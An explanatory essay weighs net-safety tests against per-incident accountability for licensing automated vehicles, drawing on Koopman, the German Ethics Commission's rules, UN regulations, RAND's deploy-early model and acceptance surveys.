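# Net safety versus accountability for single failures in deciding whether to deploy AI

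## Two tests for deciding whether a machine may be deployed

When a machine takes over a dangerous task from people, it can reduce the total number of people harmed but still harm some who would otherwise have been safe. Driving is the clearest case. Road crashes kill more than 36,000 people a year in the United States. A fleet of automated cars that crashed less often than human drivers would save many of those lives, but it would also kill some people in crashes that no human driver would have caused. Safety officials, engineers and philosophers disagree about how much those crashes should count in deciding whether to allow the cars on the road.

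The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents US state and territorial highway safety offices, emphasizes overall safety. Its chief executive, Jonathan Adkins, argued in GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026) that people should judge driverless cars by "consistent data collected over millions of miles" and not overreact to a viral video or an "isolated incident." He was responding to a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that driverless cars operated by Waymo, a robotaxi company, had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers.

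Earlier the same year, Philip Koopman had argued against that standard in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about thirty years, considers net statistical safety "too abstract" to settle the matter and expects stories about individual failures to overwhelm it. He imagines a robotaxi hitting a child on a sled in a crosswalk because its training did not cover sleds. He thinks no statistical analysis would hold up against a picture of that child.

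These positions draw on two tests. The net safety test permits deployment if a system lowers total expected harm; a German government commission adopted a version called "positive risk balance." Per-incident accountability requires someone to explain each harmful failure, answer for it, compensate the victim and correct the cause, whatever the overall record. Neither Adkins nor Koopman relies on only one test. Adkins also wants officials to have the tools to identify and respond to emerging safety issues, which is a form of correction. Koopman calls a lower crash rate "table stakes," one of several conditions a fleet must meet. They disagree about a fleet that passes one test and fails the other.

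### Four meanings of accountability

Koopman (2023) told a US House committee that the federal government should make manufacturers disclose their crashes and hold them accountable for safety problems their computer drivers cause. "Accountable" could mean at least four things here, and a company can be accountable in one sense but not the others.

Accountability could mean that the company has to establish why a failure happened and tell the public. The journalist Junko Yoshida and Koopman, in *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success*, want companies to give the specific reason for an incident, list the steps they are taking to prevent another, and publish a running record of whether things are improving. They ask for the record partly because some promised fixes have not prevented similar incidents. Aviation offers a precedent for public explanation. After the football coach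 Knute Rockne died in a 1931 plane crash, public grief forced the US Department of Commerce to release all its accident reports for the first time, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*. The accident rate in the 1930s fell to around a tenth of the previous decade's. The reports don't account for all of that drop, because a 1926 law had also put the department in charge of licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and enforcing air traffic rules.

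Accountability can also mean blame, or finding a person or company at fault. Koopman regards blame mainly as a way to decide who pays, and as a poor guide to safety. Koopman's *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* describes a robotaxi that turned left in front of a speeding oncoming car. The crash injured one person in each vehicle. The company assigned most of the fault to the other driver and did not count the crash against its own record, but the turn was a bad decision regardless of how much the other driver was at fault.

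A company may compensate a victim through a settlement that admits nothing, in which case the public learns neither what caused the crash nor who was at fault. Payment also does not guarantee any change to the machine. Koopman notes that if insurance covers the loss and the business still makes money at a somewhat higher premium, the manufacturer has only a weak incentive to improve the design.

Finally, correction means changing or withdrawing the machine so that the failure does not recur. In one case, two robotaxis from the same company hit the same vehicle while a tow truck was hauling it. Nobody was hurt. The company complained in its report that the towed vehicle was "improperly" positioned, but it later fixed the problem in its own cars through a recall. Correction also matters more for a fleet than for a single human driver, because all the cars in a fleet have essentially the same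 driver, and a fault that engineers leave in place stays in every car.

### A city with 100 road deaths

Suppose that human drivers kill 100 people a year in a city and that machines would kill 60, of whom 45 would have died anyway. The machines would save 55 of the original 100 and kill 15 other people, for a net gain of 40 lives. In *The Ethics of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars Are Far Murkier* (2013), the philosopher Patrick Lin gave a national example with the same structure, in which automated cars halve the 32,000 annual US road deaths of the time, for example by saving 20,000 people while being implicated in 4,000 new deaths. The new deaths need not involve a spectacular malfunction, because changing who drives also changes the timing and circumstances of traffic, and therefore which crashes occur and who is in the way.

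Under the net safety test, the city may deploy the machines because they save 55 people and kill 15 others, a net gain of 40 lives. Only the net gain matters, so the answer would be the same if the machines saved 40 people and killed nobody new, or if they saved all 100 and killed 60 others. Lin doubted that people would be indifferent between such outcomes. In his most extreme version, the cars save all 32,000 of the year's victims and kill 31,000 different people, for a net gain of 1,000. A defender of the test might respond by requiring the lives saved to be at least some multiple of the new deaths. In the city the ratio is 55 to 15, or about 3.7, so the machines would meet a requirement of three to one but not four to one. Lin objects that no principle determines which multiple to choose.

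Lin also gives a better defense of the trade. If only chance determined who the original 100 were, there was no reason why they in particular should have died, and nobody has a right never to be the victim of an accident. So replacing some of them with other unlucky people violates no one's rights. Many people seem comfortable with this. Lin reports that when the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith put a similar dilemma to audiences, they were largely unconcerned if more people were saved than killed. But the argument depends on the new deaths being as random as the old ones. It is much weaker if the 15 are all cyclists, say, or all people the cars failed to detect for the same reason.

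Per-incident accountability starts with the people who died and their families. The families of the 15 can ask what happened, who is responsible, what they are owed and whether it will happen again, and pointing to the 55 survivors answers none of these questions. But the demand for answers has to cover all 60 deaths, because nobody can tell which 15 of the dead would have survived the year under human drivers. Investigators can sometimes establish that a careful human would have avoided a particular crash, but that doesn't show whether the victim would have survived the year. What matters for each death is therefore whether the machine failed. Some of the 45 may have died because of a fault that engineers could have fixed, and some of the 15 may have died in crashes that no driver could have avoided.

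The two tests are compatible up to this point. The city could deploy the machines because of the net gain of 40 lives, and the operator would then owe an explanation, compensation and a repair for each of the 60 deaths that a failure caused. The tests conflict when per-incident accountability becomes a condition for staying on the road. If the city withdraws the fleet after a death until engineers find and fix the cause, and human drivers take over in the meantime, each month of withdrawal results in a little over three additional deaths on average.

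### Automated driving and harm per mile

Figures for real fleets are less clear-cut than 100 and 60. To compare a fleet with human drivers, analysts need to know which cars are actually driving themselves, under what conditions, and how far they have driven.

An automated driving system is hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions, with no human supervising. The usual vocabulary comes from the engineering standards body SAE, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) distinguishes six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Levels 1 and 2 only assist a human driver, Level 1 with either steering or speed and Level 2 with both. At Levels 3 to 5 the system does all the driving. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, gives the rule of thumb that if you have to pay attention,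 you are still driving. At Level 3 a person must take over when the system prompts them, to keep the trip safe. A Level 4 system does not need a person for safety but cannot reach every destination without one. A Level 5 system can go anywhere.

The levels apply to the feature in use, not to the car, so one car can operate at different levels on the same trip. They also affect who can answer for a crash. Under SAE's definitions, a person using driver assistance is still the driver even when they neglect the road, whereas an empty robotaxi has no human driver on board.

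An automated driving system's operating domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to work. One system might handle only traffic jams on freeways, and another only a single neighborhood in good weather. A good record in those conditions is no evidence of how the same cars would do in snow.

Harm per mile is the number of crashes, injuries or deaths divided by the distance driven. Analysts usually count deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, but they count crashes per million miles because crashes are much more common. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, estimates in *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) that 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles. Smart Cities Dive reported the IIHS comparison as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for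 human drivers.

A crash count without mileage is weak evidence about safety. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report certain crashes that occur within 30 seconds of an automated driving system being in use, but not how many miles their vehicles travel. A company with more reported crashes may therefore just have a larger fleet.

When a crash involves several vehicles, Koopman divides each death equally among them, so a robotaxi in a three-vehicle crash with one death is assigned a third of a death. Its share is the same whether or not it caused the crash, which Koopman admits can seem unfair either way. He argues that any other method would count some deaths twice or miss some, and the fleet's rate would no longer equal its deaths divided by its miles.

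The net safety test depends on total deaths, so even a correct rate per mile is not enough to apply it. Koopman points out that cheap robotaxi rides are likely to increase the distance people travel by car. If the machines in the imaginary city cut deaths per mile by 40 percent but traffic grew by two-thirds, the city would still have 100 deaths a year.

### How the tests disagree

In Koopman's main thought experiment, every car in the United States becomes automated overnight, and road deaths drop from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. But each of the 10,000 victims is a child in a marked crosswalk in a school zone, hit by a car that was speeding and had just run a red light. Koopman does not expect this to happen, but uses the example to show that the total number of deaths is not the only thing that matters. The fleet easily passes the net safety test but fails per-incident accountability,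 because the same flagrant failure recurs 10,000 times a year and nobody has corrected it.

Much of Koopman's argument here is a prediction about headlines and public acceptance, and the public can reject a technology for bad reasons. A supporter of the net safety test could agree that people would be outraged and still argue that returning to human drivers would kill 30,000 more people a year. Koopman allows in a footnote that acceptance may have to start with somewhat fewer lives saved, so long as the cars meet other conditions. A more persuasive reply is that the choice is rarely between this fleet and no fleet. Cars repaired to stop at red lights would still save the 30,000 people, and most of the children too, but a regulator who asked only whether total deaths had fallen would have no grounds to require the repair.

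The tests can also disagree in the opposite direction. Koopman imagines a robotaxi that brakes harder than human drivers expect, so they keep running into the back of it. Arguably, none of these crashes is the robotaxi's fault, but its crash rate could still be twice that of human drivers, with twice as many people injured.

Early test data showed a similar pattern. Schoettle and Sivak (2015), in *A Preliminary Analysis of Real-World Crashes Involving Self-Driving Vehicles*, examined 11 crashes over about 1.2 million miles, nearly all of them driven by Google's cars. The self-driving car was at fault in none. Eight were rear-end collisions, and in eight the self-driving car was stopped or moving at 5 miles per hour or less. Yet the self-driving cars had 9.1 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.1 for conventional cars after adjusting for crashes not reported to the police. This is weak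 evidence that the self-driving cars were more dangerous. There were so few crashes that the 95 percent confidence interval (4.5 to 16.3) overlapped with the one for conventional cars (3.5 to 4.7), and all the injuries were minor. California also required the companies to report every crash, so part of the gap may come from minor collisions that human drivers would not report. The data do show that self-driving cars can have a high crash rate without being at fault in any of the crashes.

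The hard-braking robotaxi passes the accountability test only if accountability means blame. An engineer who had to explain the crashes would soon notice the braking and could correct it. Koopman's other, more difficult example is a city full of automated cars that all drive as well as an average 18-year-old, with quick reactions and immature judgment but no specific design fault. The company could explain each crash as a missed cue or a poor decision and pay every victim, but its engineers would still find no particular defect to fix. A recall would not help either, since US regulators recall cars for defects they can identify and don't usually act just because one model crashes more than others for unknown reasons. Yet the city's roads could become more dangerous than before, because most human drivers are older and safer than 18-year-olds. Someone would have to compare crash rates to find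 that out.

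## What the German positive risk balance requires

The German transport ministry appointed a commission in 2016 to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. Its fourteen members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of a motorists' club and a consumer federation. In June 2017 the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published twenty rules, mainly for Level 4 and Level 5 systems.

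Under rule 2, which sets out the positive risk balance, licensing an automated system "is not justifiable unless it promises" less harm than human driving causes. The balance is a necessary condition for licensing, and a system that only matches human drivers fails it. The regulator has to judge the balance from a forecast. Later in the report the Commission restates the condition as being "statistically safer than human drivers," but leaves open how much safer a system must be and which methods would give reliable confidence in the result.

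Two other rules seem to turn the balance into a sufficient condition. Under rule 3, technically unavoidable residual risks are no argument against introducing automated driving if the balance is "fundamentally positive." Under rule 6, introduction may even be "socially and ethically mandated" if it can prevent harm. A supporter of the net safety test could combine the three rules to argue that the machines must reduce harm, that the remaining deaths are no objection once they do, and that the state may then have a duty to let them drive. In the imaginary city with 100 road deaths a year, this argument would justify allowing the machines that kill 60.

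The argument is wrong about the remaining deaths, because rule 3 excuses only unavoidable ones. Rule 5 requires developers to use every available technical means of preventing accidents, including better sensors and brakes, warnings to people at risk, and a narrower operating domain. Koopman's imagined fleet, which saves 30,000 people a year but runs red lights in school zones, has a positive balance. Rule 3 still would not excuse the crashes it causes by running those lights, because engineers know how to make a car stop at a red light.

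Under other rules, too, a safety gain is only one requirement. Systems that keep learning while they drive must produce a gain and also meet the safety requirements for controlling a vehicle. In Rule 6, the Commission wrote only that introducing automated driving systems "may be" mandated, and it called a legal obligation to use fully automated cars ethically questionable. It wrote that "There is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom," and argued that a general improvement in safety could not by itself justify compulsory use, because people are free to decline a technology and some enjoy driving.

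So the balance is necessary but not sufficient. Still, a regulator who follows the rules cannot refuse a fleet with a positive balance just because the fleet will sometimes kill people in ways nobody could have prevented.

### Rules that protect individuals

Rule 2 puts the protection of individuals ahead of "all other utilitarian considerations," and rule 9 applies this to unavoidable crashes. The car may not choose between people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition. Programmers may not offset victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable." People who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who do not. A car whose brakes have failed may not swerve onto the pavement and hit a pedestrian to save its passengers, however many there are.

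Several rules for the aftermath of a crash cover most of what per-incident accountability requires. For explanation, rule 8 proposes an independent public agency, such as a federal bureau for investigating accidents with automated vehicles, to work through the lessons systematically. Rule 16 provides for records of whether the person or the system was in control. For compensation, rule 10 shifts accountability from motorists to manufacturers, operators and the bodies that make infrastructure, policy and legal decisions, and rule 11 applies the principles of product liability. For correction, rule 11 requires manufacturers or operators to keep monitoring delivered systems and improve them where possible and reasonable. The Ethics Commission also wanted manufacturers to send the errors they find to a shared catalog of scenarios at a public institution.

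These demands are weaker than they look. The Commission called the investigation agency desirable but did not make licensing depend on it. It also set no deadline for a repair and did not say whether a fleet with a known fault may keep driving in the meantime, so it left open what to do when the two tests conflict.

### Unidentified victims and "equal measure"

If nobody may offset victims against one another, it is hard to see how a state can license machines that save 55 people and kill 15 others. The Commission came closest to an answer when it discussed the narrower question of how to program a car for an unavoidable crash. There it had to deal with a ruling that seemed to forbid any such offsetting.

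Germany's Aviation Security Act allowed the armed forces to shoot down a plane that someone intended to use as a weapon against people on the ground. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) struck the provision down. The judges held that a state that kills innocent passengers to save others treats them as mere objects, which violates human dignity and the right to life. They would have allowed an attack on a plane carrying only the attackers, who are responsible for the danger and can end it by turning back. But the court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), explains that the provision was void even for such planes because the federation had no power to pass it.

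The judges also rejected the main arguments for shooting down the plane. They called the idea that passengers consent by boarding "an entirely preposterous fiction." They answered the argument that the passengers are doomed anyway by saying that a life has the same protection however little of it remains, and that officials on the ground can rarely be sure that nobody on board will survive. The state must protect the people on the ground, but it may use only constitutional means.

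The Federal Constitutional Court refused to permit shooting down the plane even if the passengers were about to die anyway, in which case shooting it down would kill nobody who would otherwise have lived. This makes the ruling especially hard to reconcile with automated driving, because the machines in the city kill 15 people who would otherwise have survived the year.

The Ethics Commission accepted the judgment, while noting that legal scholars and ethicists dispute it, and distinguished crash programming in two ways. First, programmers work with probabilities and do not know who the victims will be. Second, the programming could be justified if it reduced the risk to every road user "in equal measure." It would then have been in the interests even of the people it later sacrifices, before anyone could tell who they were. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who sat on the Commission, drew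 the same contrast in the Technical University of Munich interview *Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies*. He said that the hijacked plane contains real, identifiable people, whereas general programming reduces casualties without anyone knowing or classifying the victims beforehand.

The Commission's reasoning depends mainly on the condition about risk. Like Lin's argument from chance, it fails if the 15 new victims in the city are all cyclists, because cyclists as a group can see that deploying the machines is against their interests.

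"Equal measure" is also ambiguous. Suppose that automated cars cut a motorist's yearly risk of death from 10 in a million to 6, and a cyclist's from 50 in a million to 30. Both risks fall by 40 percent, but the cyclist's falls by five times as much in absolute terms. The Commission did not say which kind of equality it meant. Either kind would rule out many safety measures, including seat belts, which protect people in cars but not pedestrians. The Commission had no objection to seat belts, so a more plausible reading is that everyone's risk must fall, though not necessarily by the same amount. Even that requires figures for each group of road users as well as a total.

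The Commission compared its reasoning to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand but is still in each person's interest because it lowers everyone's risk of infection. The comparison works for a pedestrian killed by an automated car if such cars had previously lowered her risk by replacing worse human drivers. It works less well for people who are known to be at higher risk. A doctor can exempt a patient with a dangerous allergy from a vaccine, but a wheelchair user whom the sensors detect poorly cannot opt out of encountering the cars. The Commission also accepted compulsion in its example but opposed making automated driving compulsory just because it is safer. A person's freedom to decline a technology seems to count against compulsory vaccination too.

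After justifying programming that minimizes the number of victims, the Commission immediately limited it by refusing to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several others. It insisted that lives may not be offset against one another, even in an emergency. But a car in an emergency follows its general program, so the Commission's position could allow someone to write a line of code that the car is forbidden to run. One way to reduce this conflict is to distinguish people the car already threatens from people it would have to bring into danger. The Commission thought it reasonable to save as many people as possible when several are already in imminent danger, but its members could not agree and recommended further study.

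The Commission applied this argument only to crash programming and not to licensing a fleet, but it carries over fairly well. Nobody selects the 15 people who die in the city, and they die in crashes that the engineers were trying to prevent, so licensing may even be easier to justify than a program that steers toward the smaller group. But if the argument carries over, the condition should too. Rule 2 does not include it, so a fleet can reduce total harm, as the rule requires, and still raise the risk for cyclists.

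### A wrong for which nobody may be liable

The Ethics Commission classified killing or seriously injuring a person with a car's software as "wrong without exception," even when the software meets all of these conditions. This is a problem for manufacturers, who know that a large fleet will eventually kill someone.

The Commission's solution was to separate the wrong from the liability for it. If an airbag inflates improperly and kills someone, the death remains a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonable to minimize such risks. The same principle applies to automated driving. When the Commission discussed human drivers, it relied on the distinction German criminal law already makes between unlawful and culpable acts. A driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several others acts unlawfully but is not necessarily to blame.

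Under this approach, the families of the 15 have suffered a wrong, and the 55 survivors do not cancel it. But the families may have no claim against the manufacturer, though they may still have one against the vehicle's keeper, who bears much of the risk of accidents under German law. A low crash rate does not show that a manufacturer took every reasonable precaution, so even with a positive risk balance, someone has to investigate individual crashes to find out why the car failed and whether engineers could have prevented it.

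The airbag comparison is weak in one respect, because an airbag mostly endangers the people it is meant to protect, whereas an automated car can kill a pedestrian who never chose to ride in one. The pedestrian benefits only if automated cars also make walking safer, which is the "equal measure" condition.

### Three older criteria

Engineers in other industries had criteria for acceptable risk long before 2017. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez et al., 2023) lists several, three of which show what is distinctive about the German criterion.

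GAMAB, a French abbreviation for "generally at least as good as," comes from the railways. It requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the comparable system it replaces. This is slightly weaker than rule 2, since a new system could pass without reducing harm. Because GAMAB compares overall safety, an improvement in one place can make up for a new danger in another.

Minimum endogenous mortality limits the risk to each person, regardless of how safe the old system was. It starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children between about 5 and 15, which engineers put at 2 in 10,000 a year. A new technology must not add noticeably to that rate, and the usual limit is 1 death per 100,000 people a year. NHTSA's estimate for 2025 works out at about 11 US road deaths per 100,000 residents. If automated cars replaced every human driver and halved that figure,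 they would have a strongly positive risk balance, but their death rate would still be more than five times the limit.

The principle of "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) comes from British workplace safety law. It requires operators to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This applies no matter how good the overall record is, so a regulator could use it to make the owner of the red-light fleet repair the cars. The Commission set a similar rule when it required developers to use the available technical means and excused only unavoidable risks. Its position is therefore stricter than the phrase "positive risk balance" suggests.

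### From the report into law

Germany passed an act on autonomous driving in 2021 and an ordinance to implement it in 2022. The act requires an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority and does not weigh people by personal characteristics. Parliament did not adopt the Commission's general ban on offsetting victims. The ordinance comes close to the ban on sacrificing uninvolved people by forbidding a car to rank the safety of people outside it below that of its occupants.

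The risk balance itself fared less well. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, found three incompatible standards in the ordinance:

- In one passage, vehicles must not endanger life and limb at all, and authorities must revoke a permit if they cannot rule out such a hazard.
- In another, vehicles must not significantly endanger people beyond the general risk that is typical of local traffic.
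- An annex on testing calls for evidence that the vehicles are safer than human-driven ones.

Only the annex matches rule 2. A fleet that caused exactly as many deaths as human drivers could satisfy the passage on local traffic but not the annex. Nolte and colleagues point out that the ban on all danger, taken literally, would prohibit automated driving altogether. An authority that took it literally could withdraw a fleet after a single death, whatever the fleet's overall record.

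European and international regulators compare automated vehicles with careful human drivers instead. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping at Level 3, and the European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426 covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. Both define a risk as unreasonable if overall risk is higher than in a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle." This is more lenient than rule 2 in one respect, because a system only has to match the careful driver. But it is stricter overall if careful drivers are much safer than drivers in general. Suppose careful drivers would kill 50 people a year in the imaginary city if they did all the driving. The machines that kill 60 would pass the German test, which compares them with the actual 100 deaths, but fail the European one.

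Regulation 157 also applies the comparison to single situations. A system must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. One way to decide which collisions are preventable is to use a mathematical model of a competent and careful driver, which Cieslik and colleagues trace to a Japanese proposal. If the model driver would have braked in time, the system must do so too, whatever its record in other situations. However, the regulation omits "equal measure." The definition of unreasonable risk covers occupants and other road users together, so a gain for passengers could hide a loss for cyclists.

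The International Organization for Standardization adopted the German phrase "positive risk balance" in a 2020 technical report, TR 4804. Its successor, TS 5083, was still in development when Cieslik and colleagues described it as covering both a positive risk balance and the avoidance of unreasonable risk. They cite the Ethics Commission's recommendations as one of its foundations, but they define the balance as a system performing better than human drivers "when compared statistically." This definition keeps the balance from rule 2 but leaves out the protection of individuals, which the Commission put ahead of it.

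The United Nations has since written rules for automated driving in general. A UN working party adopted a draft in January 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), and the forum of governments responsible for vehicle rules approved it in June. A manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and performs at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). It must also have an audited safety management system, monitor and report its vehicles' performance on the road, and equip them to record safety data. Monitoring and recording make it easier to explain individual failures, which a comparison with a human driver cannot do.

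The strictness of the comparison is less certain. A 2026 proposal for official guidance, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they define and apply it, and no method would count as better than the others, so two companies could win approval by comparing their cars with quite different drivers.

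The rules exist in two versions with the same content, under two treaties. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that countries in a 1958 agreement, including Japan, the United Kingdom and EU members, will accept one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition. The 1998 version was adopted in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

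UN Regulation 185, the version under the 1958 treaty, is not yet in force as of December 2026, although UN News had expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the treaty's members on 30 July and gave them six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

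## When deploying earlier saves more lives

The German Ethics Commission wanted automated cars to cause less harm than human drivers but did not decide how much less. A regulator could license the cars as soon as they are slightly safer than people, or hold them back until they are nearly perfect. Human drivers would go on killing people during the delay, so holding the cars back is less cautious than it looks.

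In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the US policy institute RAND compared selling automated cars to the public once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Over the long term, waiting did not reduce deaths under any of the conditions they modeled, and under some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

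RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), a summary for general readers, describes two of the 500 futures RAND modeled. In one, Americans can buy autonomous cars in 2020 that are 10 percent safer than the average driver. The cars are about 90 percent safer by 2035, and after 40 years they account for 80 percent of miles traveled. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other future, regulators insist on near-perfection, so the cars do not go on sale until 2040. People then adopt them faster, and the cars account for 80 percent of miles after 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved 580,000 lives.

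No one could buy such a car in 2020, but Kalra and Groves did not offer these dates as forecasts. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) explains that users supply their own assumptions about adoption, improvement and travel, and the model calculates the resulting deaths. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and stated that neither he nor his employers had influenced the report.

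### Launching now or waiting in the imaginary city

A simplified version of the model shows which assumptions matter. In an imaginary city, human drivers kill 100 people a year, or 1,000 a decade. The number of lives machines save in a decade is 1,000 times their share of all driving, times the fraction by which they are less deadly than human drivers.

Suppose self-driving cars are 10 percent safer than human drivers today. If a city launches them now, their share of driving grows by 20 percentage points a decade, and they become 50 percent safer than human drivers in the second decade and 90 percent safer from the third. If the city waits until they are 90 percent safer, engineers have only small test fleets to learn from and don't reach that level until the fourth decade. The cars then start with a 20 percent share of driving.

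| | Decade 1 | Decade 2 | Decade 3 | Decade 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of driving if the city launches now | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | |
| How much safer than people | 10% | 50% | 90% | 90% | |
| Lives saved by launching now | 20 | 200 | 540 | 720 | 1,480 |
| Lives saved by waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 180 | 180 |

Launching now saves 1,300 more lives, and nearly all of the gain depends on the cars improving after launch. If they stayed at 10 percent, launching now would save 200 lives over the four decades, barely more than waiting does. To improve the cars, engineers have to find out why one failed and change the design, as per-incident accountability requires. Driving more miles is not enough. A company that paid its victims but left the faults in place would lose most of the benefit that justified launching early.

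The machines' safety at launch has little effect on the total number of lives saved. If they were 10 percent more dangerous than people in the first decade, they would cause 20 extra deaths instead of preventing 20, and launching now would still save 1,440 lives in total. The argument could therefore justify releasing machines that are worse than human drivers, provided they improve fast enough. Kalra and Groves raise this trade-off between small risks now and larger gains later. A regulator who applied a net safety test to each decade separately would forbid such a launch, but would allow it if the test covered all forty years. The German rule does not specify a period.

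### Improvement without deployment

RAND argues that deployment improves the software by exposing it to varied roads, weather and situations. In 2017 developers had only small fleets with trained safety drivers, so they gained that experience slowly. But engineers might learn as much from simulation and longer testing. In that case, the city that waits could in the third decade launch vehicles that are 90 percent safer and save 540 lives. The city that launches now would still save 940 more, because its residents would have had two extra decades to switch.

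In RAND's own example, too, most of the harm from waiting comes from how long people take to replace human driving once the cars are available. With early sales, the cars become 90 percent safer by 2035 instead of 2040, so slower learning accounts for only five of the twenty years of delay.

The gap nearly closes if adoption catches up as well. Suppose people in the waiting city were so impressed by near-perfect machines that they immediately used them as much as people in the early city did. Waiting would then save 1,260 lives, and launching now would save only 220 more, all in the first two decades.

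Even then, waiting does not save more lives, because every mile that a safer machine drives in place of a human reduces expected deaths. Waiting could save more lives only if launching early did lasting damage. For example, early buyers might keep cars that can't be upgraded, which is why Kalra and Groves made upgradeability one of the model's inputs. Launching early might also add a lot of new traffic or turn the public against the machines.

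### Extra driving

Koopman's warning that cheap rides would increase travel matters most for self-driving cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers. If a car is 10 percent safer, its safety gain disappears once it adds one mile of new travel for every nine miles it takes over from human drivers, whereas a car that is 90 percent safer could add nine new miles for every mile it takes over before that happened.

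In the city's first decade, a rise in total travel of just over 2 percent would cancel out the 20 lives saved. In the fourth decade, a rise of 50 percent, all of it in automated cars, would only reduce the lives saved from 720 to 670. Induced travel is therefore a good reason to doubt that a 10 percent improvement per mile will save anyone at first, but it gives little reason to expect that waiting would save more lives over forty years.

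It is uncertain how much automated vehicles would increase travel. The *Innovation Highway Report* from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, estimates that older people would travel 2.5 billion more miles a year if moderately capable automated vehicles made up a quarter of US vehicles. That is less than 0.1 percent of the roughly 3.3 trillion miles Americans drive each year. But the estimate excludes commuters who accept longer trips because they no longer have to drive, and empty cars moving between passengers. A count of deaths also leaves out the benefit of the extra miles to older people who could not otherwise get around.

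### Backlash

Kalra thought that public anger over a crash, even one involving a relatively safe car, could "grind the industry to a halt," which might lead to the most deaths of all. So although launching early saved more lives in her model, she suggested that the right time to launch is probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect."

Suppose, in the worked example, that a horrifying crash in the first decade turns the city against the machines for good, so that launching early saves only 20 lives. If waiting carries no such risk, it gives the better expected result only when the backlash is more than 89 percent likely. The threshold falls to 64 percent if engineers learn just as fast without deployment, and to 15 percent if adoption catches up too. A modest risk of backlash can therefore change the decision, but only for someone who doubts that early deployment speeds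 up learning and adoption. These thresholds also favor waiting, because they leave out the backlash that near-perfect machines could provoke when they kill people.

Past crashes have not permanently halted the deployment of self-driving cars. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) cites American Automobile Association (AAA) polls in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63 percent in late 2017 to 73 percent in April 2018. Between the two polls, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In a 2025 AAA survey reported by InsideEVs, 61 percent were afraid. The robotaxi company Cruise collapsed after a crash in 2023, but its competitor Waymo kept expanding. On this evidence, backlash can ruin a company without stopping the technology, though nobody has seen how the public would react to a fleet that kills thousands of people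 a year.

### How much safer people want machines to be

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China about how much traffic risk they would accept, asking some about human-driven cars and the others about self-driving ones. Participants rated whether they would accept various levels of risk, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. The researchers then compared the levels that the same share of each group would accept, and found that self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones.

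Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, reanalyzed the Chinese data and surveyed another 549 people in South Korea. The ratio for deaths was 4.7 in China and 5.5 in South Korea, and the ratio for injuries was 2.4 and 4.0. Participants did not choose these multiples themselves, and their answers are hard to take literally. Half of the Korean group would accept a yearly risk of death from human-driven cars of no more than about 1 in 100,000, but the actual risk they lived with was 8.5 in 100,000.

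Liu and colleagues also asked 292 Chinese students and 273 Korean students to imagine a taxi ride, either with a human driver or in a self-driving car, and described both as being as safe as the average human driver. On a ten-point scale of how acceptable the risk was, the Chinese students gave the human driver 5.4 and the self-driving car 4.7, and the Korean students gave them 4.6 and 4.0. Another 120 Koreans, told that the self-driving car was five times as safe, accepted its risk as readily as the human driver's. The researchers did not test whether two or three times as safe would have been enough.

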